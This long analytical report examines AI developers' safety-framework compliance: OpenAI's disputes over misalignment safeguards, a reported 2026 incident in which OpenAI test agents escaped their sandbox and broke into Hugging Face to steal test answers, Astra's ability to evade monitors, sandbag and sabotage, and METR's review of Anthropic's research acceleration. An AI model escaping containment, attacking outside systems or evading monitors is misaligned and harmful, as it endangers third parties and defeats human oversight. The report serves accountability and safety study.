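The Midas Project's complaint was well founded. The framework, most naturally read, required OpenAI to have misalignment safeguards, and by the company's own account its monitoring was not good enough to count as one. But only OpenAI has several of the facts needed to determine whether it broke the rule.

One unresolved question is what OpenAI's staff meant when they wrote the rule. Drafts or messages from early 2025 might show whether they always had autonomy in mind or somebody thought of it only when a model was about to reach High. Another is whether the internal deployment was "large-scale", a term the framework doesn't define. It probably was, since OpenAI described its monitoring of internal Codex use as large-scale, and its developers said that the Codex team had used early versions of the model to debug the model's own training and diagnose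 test results. In its note on the ambiguity, OpenAI didn't argue that the deployment was too small to count.

Those early versions also make the alleged violation harder to date. The requirement at issue covers OpenAI's internal use of the model, although most accounts treat the public release as the moment of the violation. If the critics are right, the breach began when OpenAI put a High model into wide internal use without the safeguards, perhaps weeks before customers could use it, and delaying the launch would not have fixed it. Outsiders can't tell when that wide use began, or whether OpenAI already had reason to consider the model High.

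The complaint concerned practice as well as wording, because the missing safeguards could have changed how OpenAI used the model. A monitor that can block an action, or a rule that a person must approve it, lets the company intervene before any damage occurs. However, the critics didn't allege that GPT-5.3-Codex had caused harm inside OpenAI, and the available tests suggested that it seldom tried to deceive anyone.

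Nearly all the evidence against OpenAI came from its own publications. Mowshowitz, who thinks the company broke the law, worries that SB 53 punishes OpenAI for making good commitments and being honest about not meeting them. He also thinks the fines are too small to matter, and says he wouldn't delay such a release by even a day to avoid them.

### After the complaint

The rule might also apply to later OpenAI models. In March, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking, which it called its first general-purpose model with protections for High cyber capability. In July, it rated all three GPT-5.6 models High.

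OpenAI also improved its monitoring. In July it described testing a new system on internal cases in which a model had pursued misaligned actions. The system caught considerably more of those actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. This was a change in practice in an area where OpenAI had admitted a weakness in the February card. The complaint may have added some pressure, but OpenAI had already written in that card that it was speeding up this work.

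The promised rewording took longer. On 19 August 2026, eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* that OpenAI was still preparing another version of the framework.

By then Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, had raised the question again. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, he recalled the company's February defence and asked, "so where are the safeguards now" (Nolan, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, 2026). The models in that incident were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so their behaviour doesn't show what the older model could do. But they had reportedly operated on their own for days, so OpenAI could hardly claim that they lacked long-range autonomy. Even under OpenAI's own reading, the framework therefore required misalignment safeguards for them.

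## OpenAI's Critical threshold and missing risk tiers after the Hugging Face break-in

When Tyler Johnston asked where the safeguards were, he assumed only that OpenAI's models were High in cybersecurity. In July, he and other critics also argued that the models had reached Critical, the top threshold in the Preparedness Framework, and that OpenAI's promise to halt development therefore applied.

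### What happened in July

In July 2026, AI agents escaped their closed environment during an OpenAI cybersecurity test, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Nolan reported that the agents ran on the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and that they were trying to steal the answers to the test. According to the California Attorney General, hundreds of agents acted together, and the attack lasted about two and a half days.

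### Had the models reached Critical?

Under the framework, OpenAI treats a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- Using tools and without human help, it can find and develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened, real-world critical systems. (A zero-day exploit is a way of attacking through a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.)
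- It can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when someone gives it only a high-level goal.

Nathan Calvin of Encode told Nolan that the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it met this definition, and asked whether OpenAI disagreed. Johnston thought the models were Critical on "a plain reading" because they had worked independently over a weekend and chained several zero-day exploits. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford said if the incident didn't meet the Critical threshold, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how that threshold worked.

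Johnston also noted a weakness in the critics' case, which is that the exploits used against Hugging Face may not have included the most severe kinds, such as one that gives an attacker control of the core of an operating system. Read literally, "all severity levels" means that a model must be able to produce the worst exploits as well as minor ones, and a single attack shows only the exploits the model needed for it. The condition also requires success against "many" critical systems. In July the public knew of two systems that the agents had defeated, OpenAI's test environment and Hugging Face, and it isn't obvious that either was critical.

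But only the first condition mentions severity. The second doesn't require many systems either, and the incident fits it much better. OpenAI gives operations "involving novel zero-days" as an example of novel ones, so an attack that used a previously unknown flaw seems to qualify. The agents also had little guidance, since OpenAI had set them a test and had not told them to attack another company. The definition is about a single model, but that is a weak reason to exclude an attack by hundreds of agents, because the framework tells testers to estimate the full capability that an attacker could get out of a model, and an attacker could run hundreds of copies too.

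It is less clear whether the targets were "hardened". The framework uses "reasonably hardened targets" for High and "hardened targets" for Critical but defines neither, and outsiders couldn't tell which description fitted Hugging Face. California later called OpenAI's test environment "flawed and exploitable". If so, the escape was a serious failure by OpenAI but weaker evidence that the models could defeat a well-protected target.

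The critics therefore had a reasonable case under the second condition, but they couldn't prove it. As in February, OpenAI could also decide the matter by "holistic judgment". In April 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the Critical threshold sounded "extremely high". It is also loosely worded, and the two together make it difficult for outsiders to enforce.

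OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review. Two weeks later, OpenAI said it had assessed its previous models, "including GPT‑5.6‑Sol", as High. It didn't name the unreleased model from the incident, the one Calvin had asked about.

### What the halt required

When a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards good enough for that level. In April 2025 it had not written those standards. Read literally, the promise would let OpenAI resume development once it had written them, even if it had not yet put them into practice.

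Two other passages partly fill this gap. In one, OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of a Critical model during development. The other applies earlier, to models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, and requires additional safeguards but no halt. After the break-in, it would have been difficult to argue that OpenAI's next models were not at least heading for Critical.

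OpenAI explained what it did next in three 2026 posts: *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* and *Path to Astra*. The table compares those steps with the framework.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What the framework said |
|---|---|---|
| After the break-in | Paused many research runs, and some training for two weeks, without saying whether any model was Critical | Halt development of a Critical model; add safeguards for one forecast to become Critical |
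| 7 August | Said it could not rule out Critical for Astra, an upcoming model, and paused Astra work that did not meet new security requirements | The same |
| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause, kept its largest planned training run on hold and promised to revise the framework | OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run | Specify Critical standards before resuming, and keep the risk sufficiently low during development |
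| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient | The Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards and OpenAI's leadership decides |
| 3 September | Released Astra as GPT-6 Astra | Release a Critical model only with safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk |

### A slowdown instead of a halt

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then let this work resume gradually under tighter controls. The two-week pause affected reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI did much of what a Critical rating would have required without saying whether any of the models in the incident deserved one. It also hasn't said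 whether all work on the unreleased model stopped.

OpenAI's announcement about Astra on 7 August went further than anything it had said about the models in the incident. Astra was a different model, which OpenAI said had played no part in the break-in, and the announcement relied on test results from the previous few days. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reported that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on one of its models because of its cyber abilities. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

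OpenAI paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new security requirements, although it had promised in its framework to halt development. The partial pause is consistent with the framework if failing to rule out Critical is different from reaching it. But in February OpenAI had treated the same kind of doubt about GPT-5.3-Codex as enough for a High rating, a decision it described in May as made "out of an abundance of caution". If it had followed that precedent in August, the promise to halt would have covered all development of Astra, at least until OpenAI had set its Critical standards.

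OpenAI could reply that it set those standards quickly. By 18 August it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements for its research systems, including better isolation of risky work from the internet and continuous security testing. This arguably satisfies the literal promise. Some Astra training and evaluations already met the requirements, but many others remained paused. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new systems first.

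OpenAI did not revise its framework in time to help outsiders judge any of this. On 18 August, it said it needed an approach that went beyond the current version, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company no longer thought the document fitted the systems it was building. Two weeks later, OpenAI rated Astra Critical using the old definition. This did not break a promise, because OpenAI had said only that it "expected" to update the framework before that point. But it described Astra's safeguards in some detail and decided they were sufficient without having published a standard for how good a Critical model's safeguards had to be.

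### The evidence for rating Astra Critical

OpenAI based the rating on benchmarks and on tests run by experts. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark that involved turning known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI worried that Astra might have encountered those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and also found two flaws that nobody had reported. In the experts' tests, Astra produced working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and gained full administrator control of the operating system.

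OpenAI didn't say which of the two conditions Astra met. Its summary says Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them "across many well-protected systems", which matches the first condition except that it leaves out severity. Full administrator control is close to the kind of severe result that Johnston thought the definition might require, so OpenAI can rate Astra Critical and Sol only High without contradicting itself. This still doesn't explain why a real attack on another company failed to meet the second condition. A short explanation from OpenAI would have helped, and it could have left out how the attack worked.

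Astra's safeguards were better than Sol's on most of the published measures. On OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also recreated the situation the agents had faced in July by giving models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems. Sol, without the protections used in the public product, tried to attack in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

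The most worrying result in the card concerns monitoring. Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests undetected and sometimes got away with sabotage. The framework addresses this in its table of research categories, which requires OpenAI to make a case for its safeguards that is "robust to the discovered capability" if a High or Critical model can undermine them.

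OpenAI explained that nearly all this evidence came from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that the evasion might be limited to tasks needing little reasoning. It also regarded training the model to behave well as its main defence, with monitoring as a second layer. These are reasons to think the danger is modest, but they depend heavily on alignment tests that, by OpenAI's own account, can't establish reliability. Later in September, OpenAI held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. So OpenAI was willing to stop a release for safety reasons, but outsiders still couldn't see exactly what the bar was.

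### The missing risk tiers

The next complaint was about OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May 2026 to explain how the company's practices met new legal requirements, including SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice. OpenAI names this document as the framework that SB 53 requires. It said it would keep using the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, which might go beyond the law. Anthropic had similarly separated its legal document from its voluntary policy.

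In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times by not following its new framework, Forlini reported. The framework covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Midas Project interpreted it as a promise to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in every category. OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and none of the three system cards included a tier for any category.

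The critics were right about the cards, but OpenAI's promise was weaker than they described. OpenAI wrote that it would estimate risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It never set tiers for harmful manipulation, and said its approach to that risk was still exploratory. It promised to publish "details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting" at launch, but did not explicitly promise to publish a model's tier. Someone could fairly expect those details to include the tier, since the tiers exist to express the result, but a court could read the sentence differently.

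The omission matters little for two of the categories. OpenAI copied its definition of Tier 3 for cyber offence almost word for word from its Critical threshold, and the Tier 2 definition contains the wording for High. The weapons tiers match the Preparedness thresholds for biology and chemistry in the same way. A reader who knows that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity can work out that it belongs in Tier 3, so adding a one-line label would have told readers almost nothing new.

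Readers can't do this for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent rating. It rates AI self-improvement, which is part of the subject, but it treats autonomy and the undermining of safeguards only as research categories. The tiers for loss of control combine these abilities:

| Tier | How well the model works alone | How well it deceives and evades |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with several steps, but below expert level | Deceives only in narrow situations with heavy prompting |
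| 2 | Broadly equivalent to a human expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably evades detection by various methods, including monitoring of its reasoning |
| 3 | Better than the best human experts on most complex projects, and works alone for long periods | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control |

Astra's tier is hard to guess from its results, because it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors, which is less than the reliable evasion in Tier 2 but more than the narrow deception in Tier 1. About 50 pages of the card cover alignment and monitoring, including outside tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, so Forlini's statement that no section of the cards corresponds to any of the four categories is too strong. But OpenAI didn't say in those pages whether it thought Astra was in Tier 1, 2 or 3 for loss of control, two months after its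 agents had escaped. OpenAI had also published o3's biology test scores without explaining how they led to its verdict, and for loss of control it left out the verdict as well.

A published tier would not have triggered any particular protection. Forlini reports that OpenAI committed to different mitigations for each tier, but the tables contain only descriptions and examples. In a separate passage, OpenAI promises to bring risks down to "acceptable levels" without linking specific safeguards to tiers. The promise to halt development at Critical is also missing, although Tier 3 for cyber offence has the same definition as Critical. The Preparedness Framework, which Nolan described as a voluntary commitment, still contains that promise. The state could therefore act against OpenAI more easily for a missing tier label than for failing to halt development, although it could argue that the two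 documents belong together, since OpenAI wrote that they jointly "describe OpenAI's practices".

OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance, that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fitted the legal requirements. The reply describes the relationship between the two documents fairly and is close to what OpenAI had said in May, but it doesn't explain where the tiers were or why OpenAI had left them out.

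OpenAI doesn't appear to have added tiers since. It updated the Astra card several times up to 29 September, and the change log doesn't mention them. It then published OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 26 October. The clearest evidence is OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from 17 November, which still organises its capabilities section by the three Preparedness categories of biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz's detailed review of that card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), follows the same three headings. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) uses "tier" to mean the Preparedness rating. OpenAI may have assigned tiers in reports to regulators, but people who read only the public cards wouldn't see them.

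### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's office accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring.

The state sued under two laws much older than SB 53. Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public authorities act to end a public nuisance. The complaint's caption names only these two laws, and the opening pages don't mention SB 53. Section 17200 allows a plaintiff to rely on breaches of other statutes, so the state could still bring in SB 53, but its main argument doesn't depend on that law.

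One practical reason for this choice is that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explained. A claim under SB 53 would probably have had to concern OpenAI's failure to follow its framework, or misleading statements about it, and the company could have argued over phrases such as "where appropriate and practicable". The older laws let the state argue directly about how OpenAI ran its tests and what it told the public about them.

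The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The state says OpenAI removed safeguards during experiments, ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also alleges other attacks, including one in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. It has yet to prove these allegations.

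The state's allegations overlap with the critics' arguments, especially that OpenAI's internal protections didn't match its promises. But in the opening pages of the suit, the state mentions neither the Critical threshold nor the missing tiers, and it doesn't identify the internal policies that OpenAI allegedly broke. The break-in gave the state a much stronger case than a dispute about wording would have. The state also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. There is no direct sign that the critics influenced the suit.

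### Did the February warning identify the weakness?

In February the Midas Project complained that OpenAI lacked misalignment safeguards for its internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex. Five months later, newer models attacked another company from inside OpenAI. Before the incident, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on major training runs. It admitted in August that it had not monitored every run in which models used tools. According to Constantin, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said OpenAI hadn't monitored the model that escaped because the company had underestimated the model's abilities.

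The critics had identified two weaknesses that mattered in July. OpenAI had weaker protections against its own models inside the company than against malicious users outside. It also set the level of protection for each model based on an estimate of the model's abilities, though it had no robust test of whether a model could act alone for long. Pachocki's explanation is an example of the second weakness.

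OpenAI later wrote that the safeguards on its public products at the time would probably have prevented the incident, but it wasn't using them on the models it was testing.

The February complaint concerned the everyday use of a coding model by OpenAI's staff, but the break-in started in a test for which OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards. The framework requires protection for "large-scale internal deployment", and OpenAI could argue that a test isn't a deployment. Even if OpenAI had accepted the critics' reading and written a Safeguards Report for GPT-5.3-Codex, the report might have covered only the coding tools. But it would have had to list the ways severe harm could occur and any notable limitations of the safeguards, and staff preparing it might have noticed that some runs had no monitoring.

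OpenAI's new system comes much closer to what the critics had asked for. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, which may help explain why the company hadn't applied it everywhere before. The full process could take an hour, which is a long time for an agent that can act in seconds but much shorter than the July attack, which went on for days.

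OpenAI has not conceded the argument about the framework's wording. It wrote in the Astra card that the framework required safeguards for internal use because of Astra's cyber capabilities "and ability to act autonomously", which keeps the autonomy condition it relied on in February.

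## What reviewers with inside access found that public readers could not

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the threshold for automated research in its Responsible Scaling Policy. METR read the private version, in which Anthropic was much less sure of this.

### The August risk report

The report covered models up to 15 July, including an unreleased one that Anthropic calls Model 2 and plans to keep for internal use. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic still considered the risk of the most serious harms low, but it raised its risk estimate for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also saw signs that AI was speeding up research.

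Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* reviews the evidence on research, including Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's Opus models were on the existing trend line and its Mythos models were several months ahead of it, but Anthropic didn't think AI assistance had caused that jump. Another benchmark, CoBench, tests whether a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its whole research staff would score about 85%.

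Anthropic treats a doubling in the pace of progress as an early warning of a runaway process, in which AI improves AI so quickly that one year brings the equivalent of a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in scale. A company could therefore cross the doubling threshold while the risk of catastrophe was still low. But Anthropic planned to finish four pieces of work by that point: ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of its AI development, systematic alignment assessments, and better internal testing for jailbreaks. By Mowshowitz's account, it had made only marginal progress on them by August.

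### How METR measured the acceleration

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse the data.

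Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and the dates when most employees got access to models. With those dates, METR could put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. Someone who sees only public launches can't tell when a stronger model started helping Anthropic's researchers.

METR estimated that Anthropic's index scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, which means Anthropic made about two years' progress, at the old pace, in one year. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

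When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

The index alone therefore doesn't establish a doubling. METR also drew on evidence it couldn't publish when it judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team agreed, and METR wrote that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised it. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a gradable result, and progress on them may not carry over to less defined work, such as deciding which experiment to run next.

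METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. This was a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on the question. In informal Slack polls, which METR considered very loose evidence, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Research overall may have sped up by less than that, because researchers who set up experiments faster may still have to wait for training runs.

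### Whether Anthropic understated the figure

In the private version of the August report, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the same document that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

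METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's public statement accurately described its central estimate. But readers would reasonably take "not yet" to mean that Anthropic was fairly confident it was below the threshold, when it had privately written that it might be above. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it mattered because Anthropic had tied its preparations to the threshold and was late with them if it had already crossed.

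Anthropic's public position changed within a week in November. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes a securities filing from the week of METR's assessment in which Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. By her account, the policy sets two conditions:

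1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.
2. The increase is plausibly attributable to AI automating research, and not to more compute or other inputs.

Cotra concluded on 6 November that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. Four days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations and overall pace rather than observations of current models. Because the policy counts expected as well as observed progress, Anthropic could say this without conceding that it had been wrong in August.

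Cotra's second condition is open to dispute. In the August report, Anthropic described the threshold as a doubling "attributable to automation of AI R&D", which could mean that AI has to account for the entire doubling. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) A factor of 1.7 would fall short on the stricter reading but would probably be enough on Cotra's, which only requires AI to be a plausible cause of the acceleration. On either reading, METR's estimates are too uncertain to settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July.

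### What public readers had worked out

Readers of the published August report doubted its account of the acceleration but couldn't show that Anthropic had understated it. Mowshowitz found it hard to reconcile the graph of index scores with the progress he was seeing. The only explanation he could think of was that progress was getting harder to make, which he wrote "feels like a stretch". He still accepted Anthropic's rating of the overall risk as "low". *AI hallucinating misleading information* noted that capabilities were growing faster than linearly even though Anthropic said the acceleration was below the doubling threshold. Both doubts had a real basis, but neither reader could have known that Anthropic privately thought the acceleration might have passed that threshold.

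A July calculation using only public figures came closer to METR's eventual answer. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that each contributor was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding and that AI helped only with coding. Under a standard economic model, a researcher's output would then rise by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

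Research also depends on computing power, so overall progress speeds up by less than researchers' productivity does. Kwa used a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which labour has an exponent of 0.55. This gave an overall speed-up of 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77. Researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of overall progress.

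Kwa's estimate depended heavily on whether the extra code was worth as much as the old code. If AI wrote 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, a researcher's output would have risen by a factor of only 1.84 to 2.08 in his more detailed model. By the same formula, the overall speed-up would be about 1.4 or 1.5 times. Kwa noted that others at METR disagreed with him, and that he couldn't critique Anthropic's own lower estimate because its method wasn't public.

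Kwa's 1.77 is close to the 1.7 implied by METR's later work, though the two figures are for different months and depend on several guesses. Public readers in July had no good way to tell whether Kwa or Anthropic was right.

Another outside critique, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, responded to an earlier claim by Anthropic about productivity. It asked for a third party to survey or interview the company's staff, which is part of what METR later did.

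The inside evidence led Lifland and colleagues, who forecast AI progress, to predict faster progress. They called the acceleration "very unexpected". Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected the fastest progress of the group, had given a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029. After METR's report, all of them expected AI to reach that point in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

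Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was less surprised, and argued that people inside the companies had been saying as much for some time. But he acknowledged that someone looking only at released models could argue that Mythos was a one-time jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The scores of unreleased models, which only Anthropic could supply, made that hard to believe.

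### What Anthropic removed

METR said in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose when a finding depended significantly on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

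According to Mowshowitz, the missing material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR had found none that would stop progress from accelerating further. This is one of the most important conclusions because it bears directly on the runaway process Anthropic fears, but readers have to take it on trust. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

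Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of the scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said they protected commercially valuable details that rivals could use to speed up their own work. This is a reasonable concern, because faster progress at other companies would add to the danger METR was studying. But a company would also want to keep these details secret for ordinary commercial reasons, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason contributed. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment. He also supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

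Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected to find much acceleration. This is some reassurance that the team didn't simply read its own views into the evidence.

### Earlier reviews and the changes that followed

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for about a year. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR worked from redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR acknowledged that its methods at the time would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

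The next sabotage report concerned Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed the version dated 11 February, and Anthropic then sent it a revised version on 3 March. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the revision, METR found the evidence generally clear but thought more analysis would improve it in places. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision's content.

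In May, METR (2026) published a more critical review of how Anthropic had assessed automated research in its February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research, citing an internal survey on how staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was small and the answer options too coarse. Its own earlier research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. A public reader could have criticised the survey's design, but would probably not have found the miscounted answer from Anthropic's summary of the results.

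METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research long before it could do all the research itself, a possibility Anthropic had overlooked.

METR reviewed Anthropic's planned changes to the report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR no longer objected to how Anthropic presented the evidence, but still thought the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had corrected its description of the survey, which was much easier than producing better evidence about the risk.

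METR had also recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators of progress. By August the company's private report included at least one, the indicator that implied 1.97, but the public version omitted that figure.

### Access on the developer's terms

Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an external review by the time the August report came out. METR therefore worked under terms it had agreed with Anthropic, which varied a lot between projects. The table compares the acceleration assessment with two others from the same autumn: METR's (2026) pre-release test of Claude Opus 5.5, and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

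| METR's project | Access | Anthropic's control over the text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing Opus 5.5 | The model itself, over ten business days | Could review and edit METR's draft | METR approved the final text |
| Reviewing the misalignment section | The internal August report only | Could veto publication or redact any part | No redactions, minor wording changes, same conclusions |
| Assessing research acceleration | Internal data and interviews over eleven weeks | Could redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

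Anthropic had the most control over the misalignment review but redacted nothing from it. It redacted far more from the acceleration assessment, where METR had seen many more secrets. Even in that assessment, Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data, and METR did not request or receive access to try the unreleased models. METR could check whether Anthropic's records supported the company's claims, but it had limited ways to verify the records themselves. The Opus 5.5 test was also not meant to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies.

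OpenAI announced a similar arrangement on 16 November, under which staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of that promise.

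Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that each assessor had a very narrow scope and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees. Apollo Research, one of the four, said its assessors would have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approached them but wasn't on a pre-approved list. None of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack.

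OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to people not on the list, and could get official statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

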